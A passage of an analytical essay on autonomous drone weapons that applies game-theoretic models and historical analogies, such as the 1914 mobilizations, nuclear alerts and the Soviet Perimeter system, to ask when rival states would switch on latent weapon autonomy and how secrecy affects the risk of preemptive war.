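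Extremely destructive weapons work differently because, if a nuclear war would ruin both sides whoever starts it, neither side can reduce its losses by striking first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that very destructive weapons such as nuclear bombs should deter war, while intermediate ones such as semi-automatic guns may make it more likely. They single out weapons that do much more harm to the side that acts second than to the side that acts first. Drone swarms could well belong in this category, because they might destroy airfields and radars in one night without guaranteeing the ruin of both countries. But Chassang and Padro i Miquel don't make this comparison, and it assumes that swarms would work better in war than anyone has yet shown.

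Their model also suggests that equally strong rivals may have the most to fear from each other. If one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it loses little by waiting, and the weaker side gains little by going first. The stronger side may still attack for gain, so peace also requires the weaker side to keep enough weapons to deter this. Likewise, fear that the other side will switch on autonomy first should be greater between the United States and China than between either of them and a country with a few hundred basic drones.

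### Whether an early lead lasts

All of these games assume that a state loses a great deal by switching second. This is true only if its rival gains an advantage in the meantime that the state can't undo by switching later.

Suppose a war lasts 40 days. The state that switches first gets 3 a day until its rival follows, while the rival gets 0. After that, both get 2 a day. If the rival never follows, the threshold is still 1/3. If the rival needs 20 days, switching first gives an average of 2.5 a day over the war and switching second gives 1, so the threshold rises to 1.5 / 2.5, or 60 percent. If the rival needs only two days, the averages are 2.05 and 1.9 and the threshold is about 95 percent, so a state that can follow this quickly has almost no reason to preempt.

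Quick copying also weakens the effect of jamming. In the one-shot game, jamming that lowers the payoff for mutual restraint to 3.2 cuts the threshold from 33 to 9 percent. In a 40-day war where copying takes two days, the same jamming cuts it only from 95 to 92 percent.

But the threshold changes if the first two days do permanent damage. Suppose the first side destroys so many drones and radars that the second gets only 0.5 a day for the rest of the war, while the first continues to get 3. The threshold then falls back to about 40 percent. By day three the second side's software works as well as the first's, but the second side has few drones left to run it on.

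A lead also matters more in a short war. Two days is a twentieth of a 40-day war but half of a four-day one, and could decide a fight over a small island that one side hopes to seize before anyone else can intervene. Chassang and Padro i Miquel distinguish wars in which the first attacker's advantage keeps growing from wars in which the victim can recover and retaliate. When the advantage keeps growing, they find that a promise of outside intervention makes peace easier to keep, even if help would come late, because each side has less to fear from a surprise attack. When the victim can recover, only early intervention helps.

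A surprise strike is the clearest case of damage that a state can't undo by copying its adversary. The bombers that Ukraine hit in Operation Spiderweb included types that Russia no longer builds. But operators chose the target groups in that attack, so Ukraine's advantage came mainly from surprise and careful planning. Such examples show only an advantage in striking first, though people sometimes use them to argue for an advantage in switching first. That argument needs a strike that succeeded because the weapons didn't wait for a human, such as one in which the defenders had jammed every operator link.

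Swarm attacks might be such a case. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to be hard to stop because they could attack from many directions at once and keep working after losing some drones. They think even small drones could do serious harm to leaders, antennas, sensors or the air intakes of important buildings. They conclude that cheap swarms which put no soldiers at risk would give states a strong incentive to attack first. If the attacker's swarm destroyed the defender's before it took off, or cut headquarters off from the crews who had to change its mode, late activation would be useless. Altmann and Sauer were forecasting in 2017. The swarm they cite, a Pentagon demonstration of 103 small drones, didn't have to get past an enemy's defences.

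The argument that rivals would copy quickly is also mostly a forecast. Altmann and Sauer call software "effortlessly copied" and think spies could steal it over computer networks and technical leads wouldn't last. They were writing about weapons spreading between countries over years, but a state in a crisis has days. It might match an adversary's switch within hours if only orders keep its own autonomy off, but writing and testing a new mode could take months.

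A long war also gives some advantages to the side that switches second. It can study wrecked drones and footage of the first side's attacks, learn which decoys fool the software, and avoid the worst mistakes when it switches. The first side gets combat data earlier, so its software may stay ahead for a while. Which effect is larger probably varies by battlefield, but a lead that depends only on software seems unlikely to decide a war that lasts for years.

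Hedging can therefore reduce the danger of preemption as well as add to it. In the 40-day war, suppose each side would need 20 days to follow the other, which gives both a threshold of 60 percent. One side then prepares until it needs only two days. Its own threshold rises to about 94 percent, because it no longer loses much by waiting. The rival's threshold also rises, to about 66 percent, because its lead from going first would now be short. But the rival may take the new software and crew training as signs that the other side is about to switch. If its estimate of that chance rises from 50 to 70 percent, it will switch despite its higher threshold.

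Before a state can follow its rival, it also has to notice that the rival has switched. A force that took three weeks to work out that the enemy's drones were choosing their own targets would respond at least three weeks late, even if it could change its own settings in an hour.

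## What a rival can infer about an activation it cannot see

Satellite photographs won't show whether a rival has switched on its weapons' autonomy, since activation need not change how a weapon looks. A state has to judge from how the weapons behave and what its spies report. The signs described here are mostly inferred from how the weapons work.

### Possible signs and their innocent causes

A drop in radio traffic is the most obvious sign that drones have been switched to autonomous operation. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous drones to be stealthier because they can keep radio silence. A rival usually can't read encrypted messages, but it can count them and locate their source. If messages become rarer, operators may no longer be approving each attack. But the drones may also be using optical fibre or narrower radio beams, or staying on the ground because of bad weather. Units often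 go quiet before ordinary attacks to avoid giving them away. The rival's own jamming may also have caused the drop.

Activation could also leave the traffic almost unchanged. A crew that stops approving attacks and only supervises them still needs the drones' video, which makes up most of the traffic. Only a short approval message disappears, and an outsider probably couldn't have distinguished it from the rest of the traffic.

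After an activation, a rival may see faster or better coordinated attacks, but these can have other causes. Suppose a drone unit usually strikes a vehicle 90 seconds after first seeing it, and the delay falls to 10 seconds. Perhaps nobody approves the strikes any more, but the unit may instead have more operators, or an officer may have approved a whole group of vehicles in advance. Software that divides targets among drones can make an attack look automatic even if a person wrote the target list. The rival also rarely knows when the unit first saw the vehicle, so it can't measure the delay well.

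Attacks that continue under heavy jamming can have explanations other than autonomous target selection. In the war in Ukraine, these include fibre-optic control, relay drones and terminal guidance towards a target that a person chose. A drone that lost its link to the operator and then turned towards a different vehicle would be better evidence, but only if the enemy knew which vehicle the operator had picked.

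A rival can learn little from a captured drone's components, such as the V2U's, about what its crew allowed it to do. The most useful find would be a log of an attack with no approval message, but designers can encrypt such logs or make the drone erase them. A single log might also show only that one crew broke the rules.

Leaked orders could show that a rival has switched on an autonomous mode, but they could also have been written for an exercise or a war that never happened, or planted by the rival's government. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats spies inside a rival's leading AI project as a good source on its capabilities. But a spy among the engineers could report that an autonomous mode exists without knowing whether anyone has ordered its use.

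Orders, training and a wave of software updates may appear before the weapons attack anything. A state that hopes to preempt would have to rely on these early signs, because most of the others appear only once activated weapons are in use. But the early signs look much the same whether the rival is about to switch on autonomy or is only hedging. Governments have probably misread preparations before. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a survey of research on conflict, cites the British foreign secretary Edward Grey, who argued that each side's arms purchases before 1914 looked hostile to the other and intensified the arms race.

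### How one ambiguous sign can trigger activation

Suppose state A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that state B has switched on its autonomy. A then notices that B's control traffic has fallen. A believes this would happen with probability 0.8 if B had switched and 0.3 if it hadn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

chance that B has switched = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4

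B would switch in 20 out of 100 such crises, and its traffic would fall in 16 of those 20. Traffic would also fall in 24 of the 80 crises in which B did not switch. So when A sees the traffic fall, it should still think that B has probably not switched.

But 40 percent is above the threshold of 1/3 in the activation game, so A switches anyway. In 24 of the 100 crises, A does this when B has not switched. A may believe it is copying B when it has gone first. B may then see A's traffic fall, do the same calculation and switch too, correctly suspecting that A has already switched.

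Fairly weak evidence is enough to bring A to the threshold. If A starts at 20 percent, a sign only needs to be twice as likely with activation as without it.

A can easily overestimate the evidence by counting one cause twice. Suppose B's drones also keep attacking under jamming, which A thinks is twice as likely if B has switched. If A treats this as separate evidence, its estimate rises from 40 to 57 percent. But if B has bought fibre-optic drones, they would explain both signs without a switch, and the second sign should barely raise A's estimate.

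A can make a similar mistake when its own jamming disrupts B's traffic. If, under jamming, B's traffic would fall with probability 0.9 after activation and 0.7 without it, a drop should raise A's estimate of the probability of activation only to 24 percent. An analyst who forgets to adjust for the jamming would still report 40 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, and a real government would struggle to find better ones. It could use years of monitoring to estimate how often traffic drops for reasons unrelated to activation, though a crisis may not resemble those years. If it had never seen its rival switch on the autonomy, its estimate of how much traffic drops afterward would be mostly a guess.

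### How secrecy hides restraint too

If A can't detect B's activation, A has no reason to respond to it, and B keeps its advantage for longer. But the same secrecy hurts B if B has left its autonomy off, because B can't easily show this to A.

Which effect matters more depends on what A would do if it saw nothing. With a 20 percent suspicion and a threshold of 33 percent, A would leave its autonomy off. Poor intelligence then helps keep the peace by sparing A from false alarms. If jamming has lowered the threshold to 9 percent, as in the earlier example, A will switch its autonomy on unless it gets reassuring evidence about B.

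With the original numbers, steady control traffic would lower A's suspicion of B from 20 percent to about 7 percent, just enough to stop A from switching. But B could switch and then send dummy messages to hide the change. If B would do this in half of the cases where its traffic would otherwise fall, steady traffic lowers A's suspicion only to about 18 percent. A then switches even if B's messages are genuine, so the ability to fake restraint can hurt a state that is actually showing restraint.

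B could let A watch the approval process, but A would learn which frequencies to jam. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the same problem in a proposal to monitor AI training, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven, partly because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

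### What models of hidden arming find

Game theorists have studied how states behave when they can arm without their rivals seeing it. The models used here are about building forces and starting wars, so applying them to weapon autonomy is an extrapolation.

In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) examine a large class of models in which two states invest in military strength and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and each does better the stronger it is. Neither state has any secrets at the start, but Meirowitz and Sartori find that states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

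If a state were certain of its rival's hidden choice, the rival would have a reason to choose differently. If some level of arms guaranteed peace, for example, a state could secretly spend less and still enjoy the peace, because its rival couldn't see the difference. Something similar might happen with autonomy. Suppose A leaves B alone because it is sure that B's drones no longer need a radio link. B could then go back to human approval, avoid shooting down its own aircraft, and still benefit from A's caution. Once A realises this, it can no longer be sure that B's drones are operating autonomously.

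Seeing the other side's weapons doesn't guarantee peace either. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) models two countries that choose their arms at the same time, see each other's forces and then decide whether to attack. If war is costly enough, neither country arms, and peace lasts. If war costs very little, it can be certain, because fighting now avoids years of spending on arms. Between these extremes, war has some chance of breaking out in every period. In one example, this middle range is a cost of war between one-eighth and one-half of a country's resources per period.

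In the middle range, the countries must use three kinds of force. Some choose weak forces that sometimes get attacked, and some choose strong forces that sometimes attack. Others choose forces that are too weak to make attacking a weak opponent worthwhile but strong enough to deter a strong one. Without these deterrent forces, being strong would be so advantageous that no country would stay weak. In a simpler version with only three levels of arms, Jackson and Morelli find that giving the strong a better chance of beating the weak makes peace more likely, because more countries choose the deterrent level. More effective autonomy might therefore not increase the risk of war, provided that rivals could see it.

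Debs and Monteiro (2014) find in *Known Unknowns* that peace prevails when military investment is perfectly transparent, which seems to contradict Jackson and Morelli. Timing probably explains the difference. In Debs and Monteiro's model, new investments change the chance of winning a war only after a delay, as the political scientist David Lake explains in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva. A rival that sees the investment can attack before it takes effect, and that threat deters the investment. In Jackson and Morelli's model, countries see each other's forces only when those forces are ready to use.

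Timing may matter more than visibility for latent autonomy. If only an order keeps the mode off, A would have no time to stop B even if it saw the order to turn it on. Jackson and Morelli contrast their results with an earlier model by Robert Powell, in which countries take turns to arm and peace lasts. They suggest that war becomes inevitable if some part of one country's forces can still change when the other responds. A mode that crews can switch at any time fits that description, though deciding to activate it is a much smaller step than starting a war.

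Debs and Monteiro find that a state whose investments are hidden may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a completed shift in power. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive proof. Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the 2003 Iraq War, which the United States started over suspected weapons programmes that did not exist. A government would probably need less evidence to switch on autonomy in its own drones than to invade a country, so such mistakes could be more common.

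The temptation to arm secretly disappears if arming costs more than it is worth. Debs and Monteiro write this condition as:

δ × [w(1) − w(0)] ≤ *k*

Here w(1) and w(0) are what the state would get from a war with and without the new arms, δ discounts the gain from those arms because it comes later, and *k* is the cost of investing in them. For weapons already in service, the state has already spent most of the money, so *k* would consist mainly of friendly fire, wasted attacks and other dangers of using the autonomous mode. If those dangers are large, a rival has less reason to suspect a secret activation. But to judge how large they are, the rival would have to know how well the software works, which may be as secret as the activation.

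### Saving autonomy for a bigger war

A state might leave its weapons' autonomy off for years to surprise an enemy later. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied when leaders should use a resource that they may lose by using it, such as a cracked code or a double agent. His examples also include sudden changes in standard operating procedures. Switching on latent autonomy is similar to such a change, since years of human approval would teach a rival to expect that approval to continue.

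Axelrod shows that, in his model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold. He illustrates this with a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. On average, stopping at the first roll earns $7, stopping at the first roll of three or more earns $8.25, and waiting for a six loses $3 because it usually takes too long.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to cyber weapons. They call the chance that a resource remains usable after a year in which its owner uses it its Stealth, *S*, and the chance that it remains usable after a year without use its Persistence, *P*. The value of the resource is then:

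*V* = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

Here *q* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* is the average gain when they do, and *w* is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. They find that waiting is better when Stealth is low, Persistence is high and the largest stakes are rare.

Suppose a state has a secret autonomous mode. Each year there is a 5 percent chance of a major war, where using the mode would gain 50. Otherwise there is a minor clash, where using it would gain 1. The mode has a 90 percent chance of staying secret and effective for another year if the state doesn't use it, and a 20 percent chance if it does. With a yearly discount factor *w* of 0.9, using the mode every year is worth about 4.2, and saving it for a major war is worth about 11.3.

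A state could plan to keep a person in charge in every minor clash and switch on autonomy in the first major war. A rival could watch dozens of clashes without learning anything about that plan. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. He thinks better surveillance could even increase the potential for surprise.

The result depends on how much of the mode's value comes from secrecy. If the enemy has a 50 percent chance each year of discovering and countering the mode even when the state doesn't use it, waiting is worth only about 4.4. If using the mode doesn't shorten its useful life, waiting is worth 13.2 and using it every year is worth 18.2. Some benefits of autonomy should survive discovery, because a drone that doesn't need a radio link is still hard to jam after the enemy knows about it. A state that wanted autonomy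 mainly to resist jamming would have little reason to save it, and its rivals might first see it in small clashes.

### When a state would reveal that it has switched

A hidden activation can't deter anyone. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) introduces the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet told the Americans. In 1950, China secretly sent its army into Korea and took the UN forces by surprise. Schelling noted that if China had entered early and conspicuously, it might have persuaded the UN forces to stop around Pyongyang and avoid a second war.

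According to Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?*, states in peacetime are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can potentially be duplicated and the adversary may be unable to counter it. Neither condition clearly favours revealing an activation. A state could load the same software onto more drones, but it couldn't easily replace a mode that the enemy had learned to fool. Once the enemy knew that the drones chose their own targets, it could spend less on jammers and more on decoys.

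B would have the best reason to reveal its activation if A planned to open a war by jamming B's links or destroying its headquarters. A might call off the attack if it believed that B's drones would keep fighting anyway. But in the activation game, once A knew that B had switched, A would switch too, and B's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. B gains from revealing its activation only if preventing the attack is worth more than this loss.

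A might not believe the announcement. If B's drones still fail under jamming, B would gain by claiming they work, because A might then not bother to jam them. States also have other reasons to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend money on countermeasures against something they don't fully understand. Since B could easily make the claim even if it were false, and A can't inspect the software, A should give it little weight.

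B could fly a swarm through heavy jamming while foreign observers watched. This would show that the mode works, but not that B leaves it on at other times, and A could study the footage for weaknesses. Closing control centres and reassigning the operators would be more convincing because B couldn't quickly return to human approval. However, that would also leave B unable to restore human approval quickly if the software started attacking B's own forces.

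A could more easily believe a warning that B's drones will choose their own targets if A jams their links. B would have an obvious reason to carry out the threat, and it could keep a person in charge until the jamming started. But B would also be admitting that it would drop its peacetime limit if jammed.

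## How far activation resembles mobilization

In July 1914, Europe's governments feared that a rival would quietly get its army ready first. They mobilized their own armies by calling up reservists, arming them and sending them to the frontier by train. HistoryNet describes millions of men reporting for duty with remarkably little confusion. Activating latent autonomy resembles mobilization because both change what a state's forces can do before they attack anyone. The historians of 1914 weren't writing about autonomous weapons, so this comparison is an extrapolation from their work.

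### How one mobilization led to another

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, a month after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to its throne. Russia, which supported Serbia, had secretly begun preliminary measures on 25 July. It ordered a partial mobilization against Austria on 29 July and a general one on 30 July. Germany and France both mobilized on 1 August.

Much of the hurry came from Germany's war plan. The Germans expected to fight France and Russia together, and their Schlieffen Plan gave them six weeks to defeat France before turning east (Sass 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). Each day of Russian preparation used up some of that time. The Germans also had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège, which controlled a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare to defend it. Germany therefore couldn't mobilize and then wait at its border.

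Other governments also counted delay in days or hours. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) quotes the French commander Joseph Joffre, who told the cabinet that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for every 24 hours of delay in calling up reservists. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned Austria that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Prussia's war minister was calmer and seemed willing to mobilize two or three days after Russia, because Germany would still finish sooner.

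Many officials also thought a state could gain such a lead in secret. In 1912 Austria had mobilized troops in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing, and Russian commanders were determined not to let that happen again. In 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped to hide Russia's general mobilization too, but red posters announced it, and the German ambassador reportedly caused "real stupefaction" at the Russian foreign ministry when he arrived with one.

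Governments usually detected signs of secret mobilization measures within 6 to 18 hours. Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on 30 July 1914. Germany had reliable confirmation by 11:45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary measures at 1 p.m. Van Evera estimates that a state could have gained at most two to four days by mobilizing before a rival that was about to do the same.

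### Whether the fear of delay caused the war

Schelling returned to 1914 in "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm", chapter 6 of *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that the worst feature a military force can have is a premium on haste, meaning an advantage in going first or responding very quickly. Armies that depended on railway timetables had this feature, and so did bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground. In his account, an accident or false alarm starts a war only by leading a government to decide that waiting to find out more is too dangerous. Schelling's remedy was to build forces that could survive an attack, so that leaders could wait.

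Van Evera argues that a lead of a day or two looked so valuable in 1914 because European leaders greatly overrated the attacker's advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence stronger. If they had known this, they could have let a rival mobilize first without expecting disaster. Ferdinand Foch, later the supreme Allied commander, claimed to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute when everyone fires once a minute, and 10,000 more when everyone fires ten times. The arithmetic is correct, but the attackers still have only twice the firepower, and they are crossing open ground while the defenders shoot from trenches.

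A government could make a similar mistake about autonomy. It might calculate how many more targets its drones could attack each hour without human approval, but ignore decoys, friendly vehicles and the enemy's defences. It would then feel strong pressure to switch first even if the real advantage were small.

Van Evera says direct evidence of motives is scarce and calls the war preemptive only "in some modest measure". In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the political scientist James Fearon finds the European record "decidedly mixed" on the broader theory that wars are more likely when attackers have the advantage. Major powers have kept the peace in the nuclear age, and states that share a border fight more often than states that don't, both of which fit the theory.

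The historian Marc Trachtenberg objected more directly in "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914" (*International Security*, winter 1990/91). He argued that leaders did not lose control to their generals or their timetables, and that they knew general mobilization would very probably mean war with Germany. The tsar hesitated because he understood this. He approved general mobilization on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the kaiser, and approved it again the next day, when Sazonov told him that war had become unavoidable.

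Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) returned to the dispute in *New Light on 1914?* Trachtenberg still doubted that military preparations had overwhelmed a political process that would otherwise have produced an agreement. He argued that governments had paid surprisingly little attention to the terms of a settlement, and that the danger of war itself pressed them to compromise. Dale Copeland thought that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, and that Russia and France mobilized only because they believed war was days away. He considered the exact order of the mobilizations a distraction. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, sets out a third view, that the German chancellor took a calculated risk on a local war, which failed partly because Russia mobilized.

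If Trachtenberg or Copeland is right, the fear of mobilizing too late mattered mostly after leaders already expected war. A similar fear might strongly push a state to activate its latent autonomy once its leaders expect fighting to start within the week, but have little effect in an ordinary dispute.

But the leaders of 1914 also knew roughly how others would interpret a general mobilization. Governments have no such shared understanding of activation. A leader who switched on autonomy to protect an air base might not realize that a rival would take it as preparation for an attack. Trachtenberg's objection depends on leaders knowing what their decision meant, so it is weaker for activation than for mobilization.

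### Comparing the two steps

| | Mobilization in 1914 | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Rivals usually saw signs within a day | Rivals might see no clear sign for weeks |
| Time needed | About two weeks | Minutes or hours if crews already have the mode, perhaps months if engineers must write it |
| Cost | Millions of men leave their jobs and the army takes over the railways | Little money, but more friendly fire and wasted weapons |
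| Reversibility | Hard to stop or redirect without disorder | One order, if it reaches the weapons |
| Whether it means war | For Germany, yes; for Russia, not by itself | Not by itself |

By Van Evera's test, a state gains from moving first only if it can keep the move secret for a while, the move improves its balance of forces, and the better balance lets it take or hold more territory. Activation meets the secrecy condition much better than mobilization did. Whether it meets the other two depends on how well the autonomous mode works, which nobody has shown in a war between equally capable states.

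The speed of activation should make leaders less afraid of being late. In 1914, a country that mobilized a day late stayed about a day behind because its trains couldn't run much faster. If crews already have an autonomous mode, their country can catch up within an hour, though this won't undo any damage it has suffered in the meantime.

Poor visibility has the opposite effect. Germany noticed Russia's general mobilization and responded with preliminary measures within about 19 hours. A state that took weeks to notice an activation would respond weeks late, even if it could change its own settings quickly. The leaders of 1914 overestimated how long a rival could prepare in secret, but the same worry about activation may be justified.

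Activation is less expensive than mobilization, which has mixed effects. Mobilization is so expensive that it can push a state to attack soon. Betts notes in *Striking First* (2003) that in 1967 Israel couldn't keep its reservists mobilized for long without risking economic collapse, which was one reason it couldn't rely on waiting for the Arab states to attack. A state can leave a software setting on for months without taking workers out of its factories, so activation creates less pressure to start a war. But responding to a false alarm is also less expensive, so leaders may switch on autonomy with weaker evidence than they would need to mobilize.

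Leaders should also be calmer if they can reverse the decision. On 1 August 1914 the kaiser hoped that France would stay out of the war and wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this would turn the army into a disorderly crowd. By contrast, a government that activates autonomy by mistake can often order its crews to turn it off. That order can't reach drones already flying behind enemy jamming, and it can't undo an attack on the wrong ship.

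Reversing an activation also does little to calm a rival that can't see it. If a country had sent its reservists home in 1914, foreign diplomats and newspapers would have seen it. Two states could both turn autonomy off and still suspect each other of leaving it on.

Activation looks least dangerous when judged by whether the step itself means war. Germany's mobilization plan included an attack on Belgium, whereas Russia could have kept a mobilized army behind its border while diplomats talked, though German leaders were unlikely to tolerate this for long. Activating autonomy in drones that are still in a hangar is more like Russia's mobilization. But if the drones already patrol near an enemy's ships when a crew activates them, software could fire the first shot without any further human decision. A government worried about this could limit activation in a crisis to weapons that aren't near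 the enemy.

### Nuclear alerts

Activation resembles a nuclear alert more than it resembles mobilization. An alert changes the readiness of weapons a state already has, takes minutes or hours, and ends with another order. In 1983 the political scientist Paul Bracken warned that American and Soviet alerts could reinforce each other, as the mobilizations of 1914 had. Scott Sagan's 1985 paper "Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management" examined the American alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973.

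The United States ranks its military readiness on a scale called DEFCON, from 5 in normal times to 1 for war. It created the scale in 1959 and first used it worldwide in May 1960, after a summit collapsed over an American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates raised the level from 4 to 3, which he considered "prudent", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. Sagan found that Gates had wanted a quiet increase in readiness, but the Joint Chiefs' order produced a larger and more public alert.

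In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States put its nuclear bomber and missile command at DEFCON 2 on 24 October 1962. A memorandum by the Air Force chief of staff documents the decision (National Security Archive 2020). The command's head, Thomas Power, then spoke to his commanders over an unencrypted radio channel that Soviet listeners could hear. The Soviet Union announced that its forces were at higher readiness but doesn't seem to have matched the American nuclear alert.

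Soviet leaders responded even less in 1973. On 25 October, near the end of that year's Arab-Israeli war, US officials raised the military alert level to DEFCON 3 to deter Soviet intervention. The National Security Archive notes that they couldn't keep the alert out of the news. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings, later wrote that its members were puzzled by the alert and decided not to respond.

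These cases are evidence against a simple spiral, in which each side copies the other's preparations. The Soviet Union did not need to respond because its leaders probably didn't expect an American attack, and because enough of their weapons might survive one. An alert can also raise readiness only slightly. During the 1973 alert, 99.5 percent of American long-range missiles were ready to launch, according to the National Security Archive, but nearly all of them were already ready in normal times. A state that could lose a drone war on the first night might worry more about a rival's activation.

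There is also very little evidence. Smithsonian Magazine counts only four worldwide DEFCON alerts. Sagan warned that nobody had seen two full nuclear alerts interact, since the Soviet Union hadn't raised its forces to a comparable level. The good outcomes may reflect the two governments' caution in those years more than any general property of alerts.

Soviet air defences reacted much more strongly in 1983. During an American naval exercise in the North Pacific, US fighters flew over Soviet military facilities in the Kuril Islands. The Soviet Union dismissed officers who had failed to respond and kept its air defences in the Far East at maximum alert through the summer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On 1 September a Soviet fighter in the same region shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. The alert was probably only one of several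 causes, but the case shows how a defensive measure can endanger people outside the dispute. This case may also be the closest match for activation, because air defence crews, unlike crews of long-range nuclear missiles, have possible targets every day.

Leaders may not get the alert they order. *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, by Sagan and Suri, describes how President Nixon secretly raised nuclear readiness in October 1969 to persuade Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was needed to end the Vietnam War. The alert doesn't seem to have won him any concessions. American commanders resisted or ignored some of the orders and carried out others more vigorously than Nixon had asked, in ways that suited their own organisations, according to a summary of the paper. A government that ordered a limited activation could likewise find that one unit had left the autonomous mode off and another had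 used it against every target in range, and its rival would see only the second unit's attacks.

### Authority given in advance

Predelegation resembles activation in another way, because both take a decision away from the person who would normally make it. In predelegation, leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use a weapon, in case the subordinates can't reach them or time is short. Activation gives the decision to software rather than to an officer, who could still look at a strange radar picture and wait.

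In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut communications with him or left him no time to decide. His officials finished the detailed instructions two years later. Under these, commanders had to guard against acting by accident or on false information. Eisenhower worried that someone further down the chain of command might do something foolish. The government began to release the documents in the late 1990s.

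The conditions, a broken link and a lack of time, closely resemble the pressures on drone crews. But Eisenhower loosened control years ahead, not in the middle of a crisis, so that commanders already knew what to do if an attack came. Such an arrangement can reduce the fear of acting too late. A president who expects his forces to retaliate even if he is killed has less reason to strike first. Similarly, a state whose drones would become autonomous only after losing contact with their operators doesn't need to switch on their autonomy early, although its enemy could then trigger the switch by jamming.

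Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control of the military, explained in the early 1990s why leaders loosen control of nuclear weapons. They want weapons that always work when ordered and never go off otherwise, but measures that help with one aim often hurt the other. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. For example, locks and permissions prevent unauthorised use but may stop a legitimate launch after an attack on headquarters. He expected leaders to delegate more when their weapons were vulnerable and the time to respond was short, and to keep tighter control when they distrusted their own officers.

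His account suggests that jamming and fast attacks would push leaders to activate latent autonomy and give up human approval, while distrust of the software would push them to keep it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that if AI makes conventional war faster, states may fear losing before their leaders can make a reasoned decision, and may predelegate authority to launch nuclear weapons. But it also notes that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and argues that states confident of being able to retaliate have less reason to take such risks.

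The Cuban missile crisis is evidence that danger can lead governments to tighten control over their weapons. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs remind American crews in Turkey and Italy not to fire their nuclear missiles without his specific order, even if they were attacked. Soviet leaders had considered letting their commander in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion, but on 27 October they forbade him to use any without Moscow's approval. Control that had loosened during years of relative calm was thus tightened in the most dangerous week. Leaders may be less careful with drones, because one mistaken drone attack wouldn't destroy a city.

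The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if a nuclear strike killed its leaders. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, most accounts say that Perimeter would notify the general staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets to transmit the launch order. Perimeter reportedly entered service in 1985, but the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

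Sources disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter and how much of it was automatic. In some popular versions, a computer launches the missiles by itself. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, said a small crew in a deep bunker would make the final decision, and the general staff would switch the system on only in a crisis. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said the system was on combat duty. That could mean it is always on, or only that crews keep it ready to switch on.

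If Yarynich was right, Perimeter is the closest historical match to latent autonomy, because it was a secret capability that leaders kept off in peacetime and could activate with an order. He also thought switching it on would make leaders calmer. A leader who sees a possible attack on radar may feel forced to launch before the missiles arrive. *Loose Cannons* (Blair 2020) calls this option, launch on warning, highly unstable in a crisis. With Perimeter on, a Soviet leader could wait to see whether the warning was false, knowing that retaliation would follow if it was real.

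The comparison with Perimeter works only for autonomy that responds to an attack. Perimeter did nothing until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, so switching it on first gave the Soviets no advantage in battle. An automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles is fairly similar and gives a rival little reason to rush, but drones that hunt for the rival's launchers give it much more reason.

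### How much the rarity of preemptive war shows

Preemptive wars have been rare, which suggests that fear of being late does not regularly drive states into war. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995), Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected the other side to attack very soon. He found three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in 1967.

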